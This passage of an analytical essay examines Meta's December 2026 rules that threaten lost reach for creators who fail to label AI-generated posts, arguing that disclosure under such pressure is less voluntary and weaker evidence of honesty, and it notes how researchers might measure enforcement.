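The threat of lost reach makes disclosure less voluntary, but how much less depends on the creator. A hobbyist who posts for friends can ignore the notice and lose almost nothing. Someone who earns a living on Instagram needs strangers to find her work, and MediaPost notes that losing recommendations also affects what a profile can earn. Once Meta has detected her post, she can hardly refuse to disclose.

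A reasonable defence of Meta's rule is that nobody has a right to free promotion, so the company is only setting terms for a service it offers. But this doesn't make the choice much freer for someone with no comparable way to reach an audience.

The pressure to disclose is strongest when Meta least needs the disclosure. If Meta has already detected AI in the flood clip, it learns little from the creator's declaration. If it hasn't, she can stay silent without penalty, so her disclosure is about as voluntary as before. The rule can improve disclosure of undetected posts only if creators overestimate the chance of being caught, don't want to take the risk, or get into the habit of declaring.

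A label added under pressure is also weaker evidence of the creator's honesty. Viewers still learn from it that AI made the clip, which is what most of them need to know. But because it counts as creator-applied, the share of labels applied by creators could rise sharply without creators becoming more candid.

The December rules came into force only on 2 December 2026, and no study seems to have measured their effects yet. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce them effectively, given its failure to remove many harmful AI videos.

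Researchers may be able to track some of the enforcement through the EU's public database of moderation decisions, which records demotions but has no filter for labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that nearly all of those posts had been removed or demoted. To find out whether the rules make creators more willing to disclose, researchers would also need Meta to tell them which creators disclosed before receiving a notice and which did so only afterwards.
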